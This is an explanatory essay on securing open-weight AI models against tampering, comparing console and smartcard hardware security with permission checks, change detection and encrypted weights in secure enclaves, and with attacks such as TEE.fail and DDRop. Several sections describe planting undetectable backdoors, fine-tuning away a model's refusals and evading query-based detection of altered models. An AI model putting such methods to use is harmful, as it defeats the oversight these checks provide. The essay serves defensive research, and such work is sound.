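Anderson and Kuhn tried to find out what attacks cost, and their results were discouraging for manufacturers. They thought the most important question was whether an attacker could be alone with the device. A bank can keep its security modules in a guarded computer room, but a pay-TV company posts smartcards to its customers, who can buy several and destroy them one after another.

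In one case, attackers exposed the working chip of a smartcard using $30 worth of materials from a pharmacy. More ambitious pay-TV pirates used machines that can cut and redraw the wiring on a chip. These machines cost several million dollars, but semiconductor companies rented them out by the hour or day, so the purchase price did little to deter small groups.

Their best-known target was a security processor from Dallas Semiconductor, which encrypted everything it stored in external memory. A European signals agency had described processors in this series as the most secure on general sale. Kuhn extracted all the secrets from some pay-TV systems that used the chip. He needed an ordinary computer, about $300 of extra equipment, and less than three months in a student laboratory. The chip could have a coating to protect it against microscopic probes, but the attack did not involve touching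 the silicon. It exploited a weakness in how the processor used encryption that neither the designers nor the evaluators had considered.

Anderson and Kuhn were more hopeful about packages like IBM's, which combine a battery, sensors and a wire barrier. But they doubted that any portable device could keep its contents from a well-funded organisation that had unsupervised access to it. A senior official at a military agency who read an early draft of their paper agreed, adding that "at most one can impose cost and delay". Even nuclear weapons had more protection than code locks. Their designers added mechanisms to disable a stolen weapon, and armed forces guarded the weapons and the equipment that held the codes.

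They advised engineers to assume that attackers would break some devices, and to design systems that could withstand a moderate number of breaks without disaster. They also called for hostile testing before release, observing that in the pay-TV industry, customers had done this testing after release.

### The Xbox One

Customers also test the security of games consoles by attacking them. Manufacturers often sell consoles below cost and recover the money from games, so piracy threatens the whole business. Chen (2019) wrote in the summary of his talk, *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, that people had modified every earlier console, back to the first Atari, to run pirated games.

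On the original Xbox, Microsoft's first console, a decryption key travelled unencrypted across the circuit board between two chips. Microsoft could have avoided this by putting the first program the console ran inside the main processor, but that would have required a more expensive custom chip. Microsoft also assumed that the connection was too fast for amateurs to record. Someone recorded the traffic and published the key. Microsoft then changed the key but not the wiring, so attackers could read the new key in the same way.

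The Xbox 360 was much better protected, but its main processor could read important secrets, so anyone who took control of the processor could read them too. Its disc drives were another weak point. Microsoft once tried to block changes to a drive's software by hard-wiring a connection inside the chip package, and attackers drilled into the package to cut it. Microsoft corrected these mistakes over successive hardware versions, and Harrison and colleagues report that the last version had no known weakness of this kind.

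For the Xbox One, released in 2013, Microsoft designed a custom main chip with the processor company AMD. Chen's team treated the console's owner as the attacker and trusted nothing outside that chip. They assumed that an owner could tamper with data in flash memory, on the hard drive or in working memory, and could attack any exposed pin on the chip. The features inside the chip were 28 nanometres across, too small for most people to modify at a reasonable cost.

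According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that a player would save money by buying the games instead. It did not try to make a break impossible.

The team put the secrets in a separate security processor on the main chip, and no other part of the chip could read them. Games, system functions and hardware drivers each ran in their own virtual machine, a walled-off environment that behaves like a separate computer. Each virtual machine encrypted its memory with a different key, so a flaw in a game did not give access to the rest of the system. The console kept essential system files in read-only packages and replaced them whole during updates, so a full restart returned it to a known state even if an attacker had changed something while it was running.

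Updates limited the value of any flaw that attackers found in the Xbox One. In a summary in Thinkst's *Hacking the Xbox One* (2026), the security researcher Markus Gaasedelen explains that Microsoft tied each layer of software to keys that changed over time, so breaking one version did not let an attacker decrypt or run later updates and games.

This approach worked against an attack in 2024, when Emma Kirkpatrick and Lander Brandt released Collateral Damage, a software exploit that gave console owners full control of the virtual machine for apps. De Meo noted in *Xbox Series X New Kernel Exploit Collateral Damage Released Online* that owners could already get that level of control through Microsoft's official developer mode. Microsoft fixed the flaw in an update, blacklisted the app that the exploit used and removed that app from its store, according to Xbox One Research's *A few things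 have happened since the last news recap* (2024).

But people had found ways to copy games from the console before 2026. The Xbox One Research group published one in the same summer and, after an update blocked it, found another that worked on two later versions of the system. In the forum thread *Microsoft's 'unhackable' Xbox One has been hacked by 'Bliss'*, one of the people behind Collateral Damage wrote that neither developer had expected unencrypted games to be accessible from that part of the system. The design had kept Microsoft in control of the console but had not kept every game secret.

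The more serious break came in March 2026, when Gaasedelen presented an attack called Bliss at the RE//verse security conference. He briefly disturbed the chip's power supply during start-up, which made the processor skip or corrupt steps in its first code and run his code instead. The attack took effect before the console checked any signatures. According to Schneier on Security's *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026), it let him run unapproved code at every level of the system, including the security processor, and decrypt the console's games and firmware.

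Microsoft cannot patch the flaw because the vulnerable code is in the silicon of consoles it has already sold. Pure Xbox reports that the attack works only on the original 2013 model, not on the later Xbox One S or Xbox One X. A commenter in the forum thread wrote that Microsoft had said it added more protection against this kind of disturbance to later versions of the hardware. The public evidence shows only that Gaasedelen's attack does not work on those models, not that they would resist a similar effort.

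The attack required great skill and complete physical access to the console. Gaasedelen had to modify its hardware and build his own instruments to follow what was happening inside the chip. Finding the right conditions took between about a hundred thousand and several million restarts, and even then only about one attempt in 10,000 succeeded. Semiconductor Engineering describes replicating the work as far beyond most development teams. TechSpot mentions speculation that others could build an add-on chip that automates the attack, which may make it easier to replicate.

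Thirty years earlier, Anderson and Kuhn had described how to attack smartcards by briefly disturbing their power supply. Microsoft had prepared for such attacks by adding random delays to the boot ROM to hide its timing and disabling the usual outputs for following its progress. Harrison and colleagues thought that measures of this kind made a stable attack almost impossible, but Gaasedelen's work suggests that they only made it very slow.

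The Xbox's 12 years and Kuhn's three months are not directly comparable, because Kuhn's figure is the time one person spent on a project, while the Xbox figure is the time from the console's release to its first public break at this level. Nobody has published how many people tried to break it in that period or how hard they tried. Developer mode may have reduced the number, because hobbyists who only wanted to run their own programs could do so with Microsoft's permission. Someone could also have broken the console privately. But millions of people had the device at home, and earlier consoles were broken much sooner under similar conditions, so the design is almost certainly a large part of why the Xbox lasted so long.

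### Why one maker's control mattered

Microsoft controlled nearly everything the Xbox One's protection depended on. It specified the chip with AMD, wrote the system software, decided which programs to sign, delivered the updates and ran Xbox Live, the online service for multiplayer games. These controls reinforced each other. A software flaw was less useful to an attacker because an update could close it, and owners had a reason to install the update because they wanted to play online. Mike Hearn, another commenter in the same forum thread, pointed out that Xbox Live could exclude consoles that lacked the update. He argued that even after the 2026 break, Microsoft could still recognise a console as a 2013 model.

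The economics also favoured Microsoft. Each pirate needed a modified console, so a $600 barrier could discourage piracy. The protection had to last only while the console was commercially important, and by March 2026 newer consoles had largely replaced it. Model weights are different because one person can extract them once and give everyone else a copy.

The maker of an open-weight model gives up this control at release. A company could build a device that checks the signature on a model's weights before running them, just as a console checks a game. But the device's owner could copy the weights to an ordinary computer and fine-tune them there. To prevent that, the maker would have to encrypt the weights and give the key only to hardware it trusts, such as an enclave, which is an area of the processor that shields its memory and code from the machine's owner.

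## Why a check attached to model weights can be removed

Without trusted hardware, a maker would have to protect a model the way software companies protect programs, by attaching a check to what it releases. Chang and Atallah could rely on the computer to execute their guards, on careless edits to break the program, and on customers having no reason to change the code. A maker releasing model weights can rely on these conditions much less.

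### Weights are data

A guard works only if the computer executes it. Someone who runs a protected program has to execute the maker's instructions, which include the guards. A weights file contains only numbers, and its owner can choose or write the software that reads them. If the maker supplies a program that checks the weights before using them, the owner can load the same file with a program that doesn't.

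A maker could try to build the check into the network itself. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows that a network only four layers deep can carry out some methods of verifying a digital signature, and those layers could run alongside a model's other layers. But this kind of check examines the input, for instance to see whether the user's request carries a valid signature. It cannot take a checksum of the weights, because the weights are not part of the network's input.

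### Small changes and gradients

Programs often still work after a random change to their code. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, deleted, copied or swapped pieces of code at random in 22 programs. On average, 36.8 percent of these changes left a program that still passed its tests. But random changes soon break a program as they accumulate. If ten such changes had independent effects, the program would still pass its tests about once in 22,000 attempts.

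A large network can tolerate a small random change to every weight at once. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola (2026) made such changes to language models with between 0.5 billion and 32 billion weights. Some altered versions did better than the original on a given task, such as solving maths problems, and the share that did so rose with model size. Most of these versions got worse at other tasks, and part of the improvement came from better formatting of answers.

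*On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) repeated the search on 18 models and found a weaker effect. For each model, the researchers tried 300 random changes to the weights, kept the 20 that scored best on a set of school maths problems, and tested those on new problems. On average, one in five of the 20 still beat the original, and for six models none did. Neither experiment measured refusals, but both suggest that many nearby settings of a useful model's weights are also useful, so an attacker can change the weights in many ways without ruining the model.

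An attacker does not have to search at random, because a network also supplies gradients. Let $L(w)$ be the loss, a number that falls as the model with weights $w$ finds the desired answers more probable. The gradient $\nabla L(w)$ lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased slightly. One step of training is

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. Suppose a model has only two weights, their gradients are 0.5 and −0.2, and $\eta$ is 0.1. The step lowers the first weight by 0.05 and raises the second by 0.02. The same calculation works for a trillion weights, and the person doing it needs no idea what any of them does. Someone attacking a guarded program has no such formula and must find the guards and work out how to disable them.

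A model's maker could in principle prevent ordinary training from changing the model by making its gradients zero. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rewrite a network as another of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives exactly the same outputs but has a gradient of zero for every possible loss. The new network has enough redundancy that changing any single weight has no effect on its outputs.

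They present this as a danger to customers, because a dishonest company that trains a model for someone else could use it to keep a hidden flaw in place while the customer trains the model further. Their theorem assumes that the customer does not examine the weights. An attacker who has the weights can examine them and use methods other than plain gradient descent, so the theorem gives the model's maker no guarantee against that attacker. A model that ordinary training cannot change would also be useless to a hobbyist who wants to improve its Welsh.

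Unlike that hobbyist, software customers rarely want to modify what they buy. A guard that stops a video converter from running after any change to its code therefore does honest customers little harm. With open weights, the hobbyist and the attacker both retrain the model, using the same algorithm on different examples. Telling them apart would require judging how the retrained model behaves.

### A permission check and its removal

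In *OML*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) try to let people run a model on their own machines while its owner controls each use. OML stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal, where a loyal model follows its owner's policies. Their open access gives users less than an open-weight release does, because the model is something like a compiled program, which customers can run without seeing how it works.

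In their scheme, a user with a prompt $x$ sends the model's owner $h(x)$, a short code computed from the prompt. If the owner approves, the owner uses a secret key to produce a permission $p_x$ valid only for that prompt. The user then gives the prompt and the permission to the model, which runs on the user's own machine.

The simplest version puts a wrapper around the original model $M$:

$$M_{\text{oml}}(x,p) = \begin{cases} M(x) & \text{if } p \text{ is a valid permission for } x \\ \text{no answer} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

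Anyone who can see the whole program can find and delete the line that tests the permission, then recover $M$, even if the signature behind the permission is impossible to forge. Chang and Atallah had found the same fault in registration schemes that depended on one final instruction.

Cheng and colleagues therefore require the check to be entangled with the model's computation, so that removing it would destroy what the model has learned. One of their suggestions uses a function found in many networks, $\max(z, 0)$, which replaces negative intermediate values with zero. They change it to

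$$\max(z,\; 1-V)$$

where $V$ is 1 if the permission is valid and 0 if it is not. With a valid permission, the values −2, 0.5 and 3 become 0, 0.5 and 3, as they should. Without one, they become 1, 1 and 3, and the network passes these wrong numbers on to its later layers.

The program no longer contains a single yes-or-no branch that an attacker could delete, but an attacker who discovers what $V$ does can set it to 1 everywhere. Cheng and colleagues add ordinary software obfuscation to make this harder to discover, and they accept that a dedicated team would eventually defeat it. They also think there is less for obfuscation to disguise in a network than in an ordinary program, which has branches and separate execution paths.

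### What a working check would have to do

They also define what an ideal scheme would achieve. Let $d$ measure how far apart two answers are, and let $T$ be the time needed to produce an answer. The scheme makes four promises:

- Authorization: a user whose request the owner approves receives a permission $p_x$ and can use it to query the model.
- Fidelity: with a valid permission, the answer is almost as good as the original model's, so $d(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p_x), M(x)) \le \epsilon_{\text{utility}}$.
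- Protection: with an invalid permission $p$, the answer is much worse, so $d(M_{\text{oml}}(x,p), M(x)) > \epsilon_{\text{robust}}$, where $\epsilon_{\text{robust}}$ is larger than $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$.
- Overhead: the check adds little time, so $T(M_{\text{oml}}) \le (1+\epsilon_{\text{overhead}})\,T(M)$.

Suppose $d$ runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for completely different ones. An owner might set the three limits to 0.02, 0.5 and 0.1. Paying customers would then get answers within 0.02 of the original model's, everyone else would get answers more than 0.5 away, and the model would take at most 10 percent longer to run.

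All four promises can hold for the naive wrapper as long as nobody tampers with it. Cheng and colleagues therefore add two security games. A security game, a standard tool in cryptography, defines exactly what an attacker receives and what counts as winning. In both games, the attacker has limited computing time but can see every weight and every step of the computation, and obtain valid permissions for $N$ prompts.

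In the extraction game, the attacker tries to build a separate model that needs no permissions. A referee then draws a new prompt at random, and the attacker wins if the copy's answer is within $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$ of the original model's. In the forgery game, the attacker sees the new prompt and tries to forge a permission for it, and wins if the protected model's answer is also within $\epsilon_{\text{utility}}$ of the original's. A scheme is secure if no attacker with the allowed time and number of permissions has more than a small chance of winning either game.

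### What the theorems establish

Cheng and colleagues' first theorem rules out perfect security against an attacker with unlimited computing power and permissions. If there are finitely many possible prompts, the attacker can store the model's answer to each one in a table and use the table in place of the model. If there are infinitely many, the attacker can fit a copy to a growing set of the model's answers, with an error that shrinks towards zero. Real attackers have limits, so the theorem is mainly a reason for owners not to overstate how secure their models are.

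The second, more encouraging theorem states that a scheme can resist both attacks if nobody can forge the owner's signatures and if indistinguishability obfuscation works for the model in question. Such obfuscation is still far too slow for practical use. The scheme is almost the same as the naive wrapper, returning the model's answer for a valid permission and useless noise otherwise, but the owner obfuscates the whole program before releasing it.

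The forgery argument is straightforward. Only a valid signature gets past the noise, so an attacker who won the forgery game would have forged one. The extraction argument is much weaker. Cheng and colleagues reason that a method for removing the check from one obfuscated program would also have to work on an equivalent program in which the check and model are inseparable, which is a contradiction. But they do not prove that such an inseparable program exists. Indistinguishability obfuscation guarantees only that the obfuscated forms of equivalent programs look alike, and any equivalent program must still be able to produce the model's good answers.

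*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, a 2024 paper, uses the same kind of obfuscation to hide a signature check inside a network so that nobody who inspects the network can tell it is there, but hiding the check does not necessarily prevent its removal.

The third theorem concerns the answers that customers obtain legitimately, because an attacker can use them as training examples. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average squared error that the attacker will accept in a copy, and $\delta$ the acceptable chance of failure. The attacker succeeds with

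$$N \ge C\,\frac{v + \log(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}$$

answers, where $C$ is a constant and $v$ measures the variety of models that the attacker is choosing among. Halving the acceptable error therefore quadruples the number of answers in the formula. The theorem assumes that the prompts are a random sample, that the original model is among the candidates, and that the attacker can find the candidate that fits the answers best, however much computing that takes.

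Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner has to stop issuing permissions before anyone reaches this number. That limit is necessary against such an attacker but may not be enough, because the theorem gives a number of answers that is sufficient for one learning method. A cleverer attacker might need fewer, especially one who can also study the protected model.

### The attacker the games leave out

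Both games are about using or copying a model without permission, so the attacker wins by obtaining the original model's answers. Harmful fine-tuning is meant to change those answers. If the original model refuses a request and the retrained one complies, their outputs differ greatly, and this is not a win in either game. A customer can pay for every permission and retrain the model with the check still in place, without extracting or forging anything.

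The owner could withhold permission for harmful prompts only if it could read them. Cheng and colleagues suggest that $h(x)$ could be a cryptographic commitment, which ties the permission to a prompt without revealing the prompt to the owner. If the owner asked to see the prompts instead, a hospital could no longer use the scheme while keeping its patients' data on its own premises, which is one of the uses they intend for it. In both cases, the model needs contact with its owner for every prompt.

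The ideal scheme might indirectly block harmful fine-tuning, because users would receive an obfuscated program instead of weights they could train. Cheng and colleagues describe the released models as "immutable artifacts". But the Welsh-speaking hobbyist couldn't fine-tune such a model either. If the weights stay trainable, the check has to survive training, and Cheng and colleagues list robustness under fine-tuning as an unsolved problem. The version they have built, OML 1.0, lets licensed users fine-tune and relies on catching and penalising those who break the licence.

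### Detecting an altered model

A model's maker can still help people detect altered copies by signing the weights file, as a console maker signs its software. Anyone who downloads a copy can then verify the signature, but someone who alters the file can publish it under a new name.

Verifying a signature requires the model file, which people who use a model through a company's online service do not have. In *TamperNN*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) proposed testing such models with queries. Their method tests classifiers, networks that sort inputs into categories, using inputs called markers that lie close to the boundary between two categories. A small change to the weights is likely to change a marker's category. The maker keeps the markers secret, records the original model's answers to them, and later detects changes by checking whether the deployed model answers any of them differently.

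If a given alteration flips each marker with probability $p$, independently of the others, then $s$ markers detect it with probability

$$1-(1-p)^s$$

For a 99 percent chance of detecting a change, the maker needs seven markers if each has a 50 percent chance of revealing it, but 459 if each has a 1 percent chance. In tests on networks that recognise handwritten digits, changes such as fine-tuning and compression altered the classification of ordinary test images less than 2 percent of the time, compared with up to 86 percent for the best markers. Very small changes still went undetected, including one that reduced a network's accuracy by 0.02 percentage points.

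Language models are even easier to monitor when the service reveals the probabilities behind its answers. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) repeatedly sent the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the first word or word fragment of the reply. This could reveal a single step of full fine-tuning. LoRA changes were harder to detect because they were much smaller. In one small model, a LoRA step moved the weights about 3,000 times less than a full fine-tuning step.

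Researchers monitored 189 commercial services for over four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. The test could not show what had changed. It could give the same result whether someone had improved a model's Welsh, removed its refusals or updated the provider's computers.

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, removed the need for probabilities by returning to markers. Their markers were prompts on which two candidates for the first word of the answer were almost equally likely, so that a tiny change to the weights would decide between them. After a single step of fine-tuning, their test had about an 87 percent chance of ranking an altered model as more suspicious than an unaltered one, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Open weights also let users compare a service's answers with those of a genuine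 copy on their own machine. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) do this in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, and their test can detect harmful fine-tuning.

No set of queries can guarantee that a model is unaltered. Goldwasser and colleagues show how to add a hidden mechanism that takes over a classifier's output only when the input contains a valid digital signature. If the signature scheme is secure, nobody without the secret key can feasibly find even one input for which the altered and original models give different outputs. A simpler obstacle is that testers need access to the model, and someone who removes its refusals can run it privately.

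## Encrypted weights that run only inside a secure enclave

The maker of an AI model could publish its weights in encrypted form and release the key only to an enclave that runs the maker's own software. People could still download the file and run the model on their own premises, but could not read or change the weights. Games consoles use a similar approach, releasing their decryption keys only to programs the manufacturer has approved.

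The hardware is already on sale, mainly for cloud customers who don't want the cloud company to see their data. Intel's SGX protects a single program, while Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine. Nvidia's Confidential Computing mode extends the protected area to the graphics processors that run most large models. Many phones have Arm's TrustZone, which separates a small protected system from the ordinary one.

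### From download to answer

Chrapek, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2024), in *Fortify Your Foundations*, describe how a company can run its model in a rented enclave while trusting only the hardware, not the cloud provider, its staff or its operating system. With small changes, the same steps would work for a downloaded model:

1. The maker encrypts the weights $W$ with a secret key $K$ and publishes the result, $C$.
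2. The user downloads $C$ and a program written by the maker, and starts the program in an enclave.
3. The enclave creates a private key and a matching public key, $p$. The hardware computes a hash of the program, $m$, and signs $m$ and $p$ together. This signed statement is the attestation report.
4. The maker's server checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that $m$ is the hash of the maker's program.
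5. The server encrypts $K$ with $p$ and sends it to the enclave, which alone has the private key needed to read it.
6. The enclave decrypts the weights in protected memory, accepts the user's prompts and returns the model's answers.

If $s$ is the hardware's signing key, the report, the server's reply and the final decryption are

$$R = \text{Sign}_s(m, p), \qquad E = \text{Enc}_p(K), \qquad W = \text{Dec}_K(C)$$

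If a user changes the program to save the decrypted weights to disk, the hash $m$ changes, so the server withholds the key. If the user instead replaces $p$ with their own public key, the signature no longer matches the report. The user also cannot read the weights from the memory chips, because the processor encrypts whatever it writes there.

The device has to contact the maker at least once to get the key $K$. After that, it could keep $K$ in sealed storage and work offline, which would suit a hospital that isolates its computers from the internet. The maker could instead require the enclave to request the key again every month. The maker could then withdraw a faulty model by refusing to renew the key, which OpenAI could not have done with gpt-oss-120b. However, the hospital would need a regular connection.

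### What the encryption prevents

Ordinary fine-tuning needs readable weights, because the trainer has to run the model to compute the gradients. Even LoRA, which leaves the original matrices unchanged, has to use them to compute its correction. A user who has only the encrypted weights $C$ cannot run these computations. The maker's program need not include a training function, and a user who added one would change the program's measurement $m$. This would block the attack that removed Llama 2's refusals for less than $200.

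The enclave would also stop users from altering the intermediate values the model computes as it runs. The maker could include a filter for harmful requests in the program, and users could not switch the filter off without changing the program and losing access to the key.

A cleverly worded prompt might still get a harmful answer. Users could also collect the model's answers and train another model on them, as customers could under the permission scheme of Cheng and colleagues. Chrapek and colleagues do not consider copying a whole model this way a major threat, because it becomes impractical for large models. But someone who wants only one harmful ability may not need a complete copy.

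### The cost in speed

Modern enclaves slow models down much less than earlier studies suggested. For *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) ran Llama 2 models on Intel processors with and without protection. On a single processor, SGX reduced performance by about 5 to 6 percent and TDX by about 6 to 11 percent. On a server with two processors, TDX reduced performance by 12 to 24 percent, partly because the hardware had to encrypt data passing between them.

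The measured performance loss on Nvidia's H100 graphics processor was 4 to 8 percent. But the H100 does not encrypt its high-speed memory or its direct links to other graphics processors. When a model needs several H100s, data passing between them therefore has to go through the host computer, which is much slower. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, encrypts both the memory and the links.

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) reports that a well-configured system loses about 1 to 3 percent of its speed when protected, while one running standard software could lose 30 to 40 percent. Most of the avoidable delay came from sending instructions to the graphics processor, which took about 16 microseconds each instead of 3.5. A step in generating text took 2.41 times as long as without protection when the software sent instructions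 separately, but only 1.04 times as long when it bundled them. Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, and they did not test whether the protection resists attack. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports a similar pattern for Nvidia's H200, where the slowdown shrinks as the model handles longer inputs and more requests at once.

Limited memory is an additional problem on phones. A compressed version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights takes up about 8 gigabytes, and ordinary smartphones have at most 24. Reserving that memory permanently for the protected system leaves other apps short, but allocating it only when someone asks a question can delay the first word of the answer by 11.6 seconds.

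In *TZ-LLM*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) reduced the wait by decrypting later parts of the model while the phone's chip computed the earlier ones. They also let the protected system use the phone's AI accelerator, a processor specialised for neural networks. The first word took 5.2 to 28.3 percent longer than in an unprotected version, and the rest of the answer was 1.3 to 4.9 percent slower. They tested the design on a small development board with a mobile chip.

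*ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) builds the protected area from a virtual machine instead of relying on TrustZone alone. According to the review *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), this design works on existing Arm chips, includes the accelerator in the protected area, and limits the software the model's owner has to trust. It also plans the computation so that the chip leaves the protected area less often. *FlexServe* (2026) switches the accelerator between a normal and a protected mode, and in protected mode the phone's operating system cannot reach it.

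For a large model, the price of suitable hardware is a bigger obstacle than the slowdown from encryption. Chrapek and colleagues put the H100 they tested at about $30,000, and they note that Nvidia's older A100 does not support confidential computing. A hobbyist with a gaming card could not run the encrypted model.

### TEE.fail and the attestation key

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that someone with physical access to a server can defeat these enclaves with equipment that costs less than $1,000. They used second-hand parts and simple soldering tools to build an interposer, a device that sits between the server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. An earlier study had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attack also required control of the operating system, which the owner of a server already has.

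Researchers extracted the secret attestation key from Intel machines that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date. With that key, they could sign a false report for SGX or TDX on any computer, even one without an enclave. They also extracted signing keys from software running inside a protected virtual machine on AMD's Zen 5 processors, even though AMD had added a feature to hide encrypted data from the machine's operator.

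They also ran AI software with no protection while passing Nvidia's attestation check, by presenting a report from a different computer. They did not break into the graphics processor itself. In a statement published in SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys*, the researchers explained that Nvidia's scheme relies on a protected virtual machine on the main processor, so an attack on that processor undermines the protections on both processors.

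The attack exploited a trade-off in the memory encryption. Intel's earlier SGX for personal computers had stronger encryption but could protect only 512 megabytes, too little for a large language model. To protect up to a terabyte on servers, Intel adopted a simpler method in which the same data at the same memory address always encrypts to the same value, so repeated values can reveal secrets. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them a software update could not change the encryption in existing processors.

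A stolen attestation key would be especially damaging to an encrypted model. The attacker could send the maker's server a false report, receive $K$, and decrypt the downloaded file on an ordinary computer, without having to copy hundreds of gigabytes out of protected memory. They could then fine-tune the weights as easily as those of any open-weight model and publish the result. One theft would be a class break, an attack that defeats the protection for every user, because everyone could then download the readable weights.

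Both chip companies declined to treat the attack as a flaw in their products. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it "does not plan to provide mitigations", because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. Intel says in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research covers its 4th and 5th generation Xeon processors and the Xeon 6, and stands by its earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope.

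### Later attacks in 2026

A cheaper attack followed in September 2026. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer from $159 worth of parts, not counting development and assembly. An attacker can install it in minutes and do the rest in software. The attack affects TDX, SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX.

TEE.fail only recorded memory traffic, whereas DDRop drops some of the processor's writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were current. Server enclaves cannot detect this because they do not guarantee that data in memory is the latest version, a property called freshness. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that designers left this guarantee out so that enclaves could cover the large memories of cloud servers.

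De Meulemeester and colleagues read the private memory of another protected virtual machine on TDX in its default mode. They also made their own program attest as if it were a trusted one, both in the default mode and in a stricter optional mode. Under this attack, the maker of an encrypted model would see the correct value of $m$ and release the key to the wrong program. The team has published its circuit designs and attack code, so others do not have to repeat the research.

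Other attacks need only software. *Mior* (2026) describes an attack on SEV-SNP that lets whoever controls the host computer read and change protected memory or forge valid attestation reports. *SKYFALL* describes another way for privileged software to recover data from AMD's protected virtual machines, and AMD has assigned the flaw a vulnerability number. If a chip company fixes such a flaw, the model's maker can refuse to send keys to machines without the update, but it cannot take back keys or weights that someone has already extracted.

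AMD has not treated all physical attacks alike, so a model's maker could not count on a fix for the next one. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*, AMD rules out a fix for an earlier attack on memory because the attack falls outside the company's published assumptions. In *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, AMD describes another physical attack that also falls outside those assumptions, but it released updates against that one in December 2025 as an extra precaution.

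Attestation also has a weakness that does not require breaking a chip. An attestation report shows what software an enclave is running but not where the machine is. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden found that an attacker could redirect a connection so that a client checked a genuine enclave but encrypted its data to a compromised machine. They tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. A model maker sending out decryption keys would be exposed to the same attack.

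A model tied to one kind of enclave also depends on the chipmaker's plans. In October 2026, Intel announced that its upcoming Diamond Rapids processors would be the last to include SGX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*. Intel will support existing SGX machines into the early 2030s and focus on TDX.

### Enclaves outside a guarded building

The chip companies' position makes sense in a cloud data centre. The customer wants protection from software that the cloud company or other customers control, while guards, locks and cameras keep strangers away from the circuit boards. A downloaded model has no such physical protection, because a potential attacker owns the building, the server and the memory chips. The attacker can therefore always be alone with the device, which is the condition Anderson and Kuhn asked about in 1996.

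Blockchain projects had already run into the same problem. Some let anyone join their networks with a machine that passed attestation, regardless of where the machine was. Chuang and colleagues showed that an operator could extract secrets from machines in these networks. After they disclosed the attack, several projects began to verify that machines were in secure cloud facilities, or to accept only specific processors known to be in safe places.

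A model's maker could adopt the same rule and approve a hospital's server room after an inspection, which would let the hospital keep its patients' data on its own premises. But the maker would have to inspect every site and trust its staff, and a hobbyist at home would probably never qualify. This would be closer to a cloud service with many locations than to a public release.

Better hardware could narrow the gap. A wire barrier like the IBM 4758's would make it harder to attach anything to the memory, but that card already had a problem with heat, and a server full of AI chips produces far more. Makers of server enclaves would also have to assume that the owner might tamper with working memory, as Microsoft did with the Xbox One. So far, they have said that they do not assume this.

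The phone designs defend more directly against an attacker who owns the device. Moon and colleagues name "malicious device owners" as the threat in their slides, and Wang and colleagues assume that a curious user may take over the phone's operating system. An owner who can attach equipment to the circuit board is a more powerful attacker than one who controls only the operating system, so these designs would need separate tests against physical attacks. Phones can also run only fairly small models, which usually have fewer dangerous abilities.

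### Fine-tuning inside the enclave

If the enclave only answered prompts, the hobbyist could not improve the model's Welsh. The maker could add a training function to the approved program. Users would submit examples, and the enclave would adjust the weights without revealing them, then encrypt the new weights before storing them. This protection seems to reduce performance only modestly. Asad and Grunseid measured a loss of 10 to 13 percent when they trained models on eight protected graphics processors.

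Letting users fine-tune the model inside the enclave would restore a legitimate use, but it would also allow the harmful training that encryption had prevented. The enclave would train on Welsh-language examples and harmful ones in the same way. Encryption does not screen training data, so the developer would have to write a separate program to distinguish harmful examples from legitimate ones.

Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed models already face this difficulty, and Casper and colleagues describe reliable detection of disguised harmful data as an open technical problem. Staff at these companies can at least investigate a suspicious job, but an enclave on a user's premises would have to accept or reject the job automatically. It could instead send suspicious examples to the model's maker for review, but then the hospital's private data would leave its premises.

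The enclave could instead test the model after training and refuse to save a version that had become harmful. Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer to a fraction $q$ of possible test prompts, and the enclave draws $n$ of them at random. The model passes the test with probability

$$(1-q)^n$$

If $q$ is 1 percent, a test with 100 prompts misses the change about 37 percent of the time. With 500 prompts, the figure falls to about 0.7 percent. But a user who could repeat the training and the test without limit would pass the 500-prompt test about once in 150 attempts on average.

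The maker would therefore have to limit the number of attempts and store the count where the owner could not reset it. Consoles use fuses for a similar purpose. Even a long test could miss a hidden mechanism of the kind Goldwasser and colleagues described. A strict test would also cause trouble for honest users, such as those training the Welsh model, which might fail because harmless training can accidentally weaken refusals.

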